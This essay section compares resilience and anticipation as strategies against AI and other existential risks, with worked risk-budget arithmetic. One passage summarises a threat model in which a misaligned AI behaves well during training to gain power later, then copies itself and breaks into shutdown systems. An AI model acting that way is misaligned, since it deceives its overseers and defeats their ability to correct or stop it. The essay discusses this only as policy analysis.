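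A reader raised another objection in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk, and the reader asks how they can know that if nobody can forecast existential risk. They could answer that they are describing a mechanism rather than giving a probability, but many people who predict a catastrophe are doing the same. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader sensibly asks for policies that would also do good if it were high.

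### Anticipation or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor described their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They want governments to aim for resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms without having predicted them.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which meant predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which meant coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning to bounce back. He thought anticipation suited dangers that people could predict and knew how to prevent. Otherwise he preferred resilience, because many imagined dangers never arrive, and the money spent on preventing them is gone when a different one does. A hospital that builds a special ward for each of ten imagined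 diseases may have nothing left for the eleventh, while spare beds and well-trained nurses help with all of them. Wildavsky also believed that people learn to avoid large disasters by making small mistakes, so a society that allows nothing new until someone proves it safe would end up knowing less and being less safe.

For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measures of four kinds:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press;
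- building up knowledge, through research, openness from AI companies and technical experts in government;
- setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against threats that people have already identified;
- encouraging competition among developers, including by letting people download powerful models.

They think everything on this list except the competition measures would help however AI develops. Competition might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise governments to promote competition cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course could be hard, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

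Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling. Relying on two or three models would also make the world fragile, since one flaw could affect everybody, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. They prefer defences that don't depend on who has the technology. A spam filter can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and controls on dangerous biological materials work whether or not terrorists use AI.

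### If the first failure is the last

The philosopher Robert Goodin, arguing against nuclear power in 1980, objected to trial and error because people can recover only from failures they survive. He thought the method was suitable only if people had good reason to expect small mistakes and could notice and correct them quickly. Asbestos didn't meet the second condition, since mesothelioma took about forty years to appear. A very capable AI system with the wrong aims might meet neither. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how such a system might behave well throughout training and for some time afterwards in order to gain power later. By the time anyone noticed, it could have made many copies of itself and broken into the systems for shutting it down.

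Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to come first. They imagine someone sending a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system an important job. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and note that developers have some advantages, such as the ability to examine a model's internals.

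The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of this argument, because it was a failure people could recover from and it came before anything worse. But it happened during a test, and testing protects the public only if the failures are contained within it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. This happened with the asteroid 2024 YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out a collision. But the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and observing an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous. With AI, some of the decisive observations may be possible only by building the system, which could itself create the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2024 that concrete evidence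 about existential risks may come too late.

The objection is weaker against measures that work before anything goes wrong. Better computer security at power stations and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA would make a first failure less likely to become a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor count such measures as resilience, so they use the term to cover more than recovery. Their version would be broad enough only if a system far more capable than its makers still needed to use routes that people had thought to defend.

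### Why AI might come first

People who prioritize AI risk can agree that other, unforeseen dangers will come. But AI may become dangerous within years, while the timing of unforeseen dangers is unknown. Whoever controls very capable AI, or the AI itself if nobody does, may also control later technologies. AI that did what people wanted could also help against dangers that humans would miss. Michael Dickens raised this last possibility in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (2020), although he mainly argued that unknown risks deserve more attention.

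Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive could change the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligent AI carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and advanced nanotechnology a 5 per cent risk. If AI comes first and goes well, it can make nanotechnology safe, so the total risk is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first and goes well, it would do little to make AI safe, so humanity faces both risks. The total is then 5 per cent plus 10 per cent of the remaining 95, or 14.5 per cent, which makes it better for AI to come first.

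But people could use the extra time to make AI safer, as Bostrom also recognised. In this example, if a delay reduced the risk from AI from 10 to 4 per cent, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be about 8.8 per cent, and developing AI later would be better. The delay would break even if it reduced the AI risk to about 5.3 per cent. The argument about order therefore favours hurrying only if people would make poor use of the delay, or if the other dangers are large and close.

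### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that succeeding at alignment would bring many problems of its own, some of them before any superintelligence existed to help. They therefore disagree with a common form of the AI-first argument, in which nothing else matters if alignment fails, and the aligned AI will solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

The total effort that humans put into research grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They expect research as a whole to speed up enormously once AI systems can do the work of researchers and the systems' total output starts to rival that of humans. They think it likely that AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

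To illustrate this, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. Physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours. Human thought, elections and treaty negotiations would not speed up tenfold along with the technology. For the people in charge, it would be like living through the past century at its ordinary pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

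MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a period to significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. They mention new pathogens, swarms of insect-sized armed drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and robot armies that would never refuse a dictator's orders. They admit that the list is incomplete and that technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them". If they are right, an aligned AI would protect people against unforeseen dangers but also help create new ones, and those new dangers might well arrive before the protection does.

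People who favour acting now accept that some problems can wait. They see little value in preparing for nanotechnology now, for example, because it will probably arrive late, when much better advice is available. Other problems need attention sooner. A group of people might use AI to seize a country before any AI system could do so alone, and a later superintelligence would then belong to them. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power in the world after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share.

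All of this depends on how quickly the inventions arrive. If they took fifty years, societies would have much more time to learn by trial and error, and the case for resilience would be stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower progress wherever researchers need long or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Their argument supports spending less of the AI budget on alignment alone and more on preparing governments for whatever follows, but it gives little support for moving attention away from AI.

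### How urgent it seemed in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Ord had given about the same figure for the next hundred years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical essay about the episode, complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from, because people assume that the makers of a technology know best. The complaint is fair for the percentages, since people who build AI models get no practice at forecasting extinction from that work. But they may know sooner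 than others how fast the models are improving.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in late 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. Hinton said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

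Narayanan was much calmer, except about the possibility of AI improving itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that AI would go on behaving like a normal technology unless there was some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. In September, commenting on Anthropic's figures about how much of its research Claude was leading, he saw no sign that an explosion in AI abilities was close. He wrote that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. But he thought that a fully automated cycle of self-improvement could break human control, and that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. Narayanan, one of the main advocates of what Wildavsky called resilience, was therefore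 also recommending some anticipation.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to wishful thinking, and its writer admits to sharing the wish. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates two kinds of claims that people who expect superintelligence tend to conflate. Some are about the direction of AI, such as that it will increasingly automate its own development, and others are about the speed and scale of the change. As his title suggests, Williams thinks these people are right about the direction. Someone who agrees with them about direction but not speed can still favour general preparations that take twenty years, but someone who also accepts the speed has to ask which preparations would be ready in time.

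### Dividing a budget

A worked example shows how these disagreements affect spending. Suppose a funder wants to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe as much as possible and can buy one unit of work, perhaps ten researchers for a year. If the unit goes to AI-specific work, assume it removes 1 per cent of the risk from AI. Ord estimates that risk at 10 per cent, so the unit would remove 0.1 percentage points. The risks in his table add up to 19 per cent, so a unit of general resilience work would have to remove about 0.53 per cent of that total to do equally well.

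The required figure is the fraction of AI risk that the AI work removes (here 1 per cent) multiplied by AI's share of the total risk (here 53 per cent). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cut in total risk that resilience must make to match |
|---|---|
| Ord's figures, and AI work removes 1% of AI risk | 0.53% |
| Unforeseen dangers are 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 30 | 0.39% |
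| AI risk is 1% instead of 10% | 0.10% |
| AI work removes only 0.1% of AI risk | 0.05% |
| AI work has a 1 in 4 chance of adding 1% to AI risk instead of removing it | 0.26% |
| Safe AI would halve every other risk | 0.69% |

Tripling the estimate for unforeseen dangers makes resilience only a little easier to justify. Uncertainty about how well the work succeeds matters far more. If AI research might remove either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the risk from AI, the benefit that resilience has to match varies tenfold, and counting past unforeseen harms will not narrow that range. Nobody knows how much of the total risk a given amount of resilience work removes, either.

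The superforecasters in the tournament gave far lower figures than Ord, but AI still made up about 38 per cent of their total risk. If AI work removed the same fraction of AI risk, resilience work would have to remove 0.38 per cent of the total to match it, which is close to the figure in the table's second row. People who disagree widely about how dangerous the world is may therefore divide a fixed budget similarly, though they would disagree much more about its size.

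The possibility that safe AI would protect against other dangers raises the figure to 0.69 per cent because resilience would then have less risk to reduce. It adds little to the value of the AI work itself, which prevents an AI catastrophe in one future out of a thousand. On Ord's figures, another danger would later have struck in roughly one in eleven of those futures, so even perfect protection could add only about a tenth to the benefit. The protection would add more if the work also made AI better at preventing other catastrophes in futures where AI was never going to cause one.

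General resilience may also do nothing to reduce AI risk, if a hostile superintelligence would defeat any ordinary defence. Resilience would then have to remove about 1.1 per cent of the other nine percentage points of risk. If the risk from unforeseen dangers is 1 in 10, the non-AI total is larger, and resilience would have to remove about 0.64 per cent of it.

Estimates like Ord's already allow for some of the work people will do to reduce the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay illustrated the problem with an asteroid on course for the Earth. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, the probability of a disaster is close to zero, but that is no reason for the engineers to stop working. The funder needs to know how much the next unit of work would change the risk, and a single probability of catastrophe doesn't measure that.

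When a safeguard is ready can matter as much as whether it works. Suppose that general resilience takes fifteen years to build, and that 80 per cent of the AI risk but only 20 per cent of the other risks fall within those years. Only about 9 percentage points of risk would remain once resilience was ready, and it would have to remove about 1.1 per cent of that remaining risk to match AI work done now. But AI research can go out of date. If the dangerous systems are decades away and half of today's work does not apply to them, the unit of AI work is worth half as much, and the share of risk that resilience must remove to match it falls from 0.53 to 0.26 per cent.

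A funder with several units to spend must also allow for diminishing returns. If the second unit of AI work removes only half as much risk as the first, a unit of general resilience must remove 0.53 per cent of the total to match the first and about 0.26 per cent to match the second. A funder who believes a unit of resilience removes 0.4 per cent should buy one unit of AI work and then switch to resilience.
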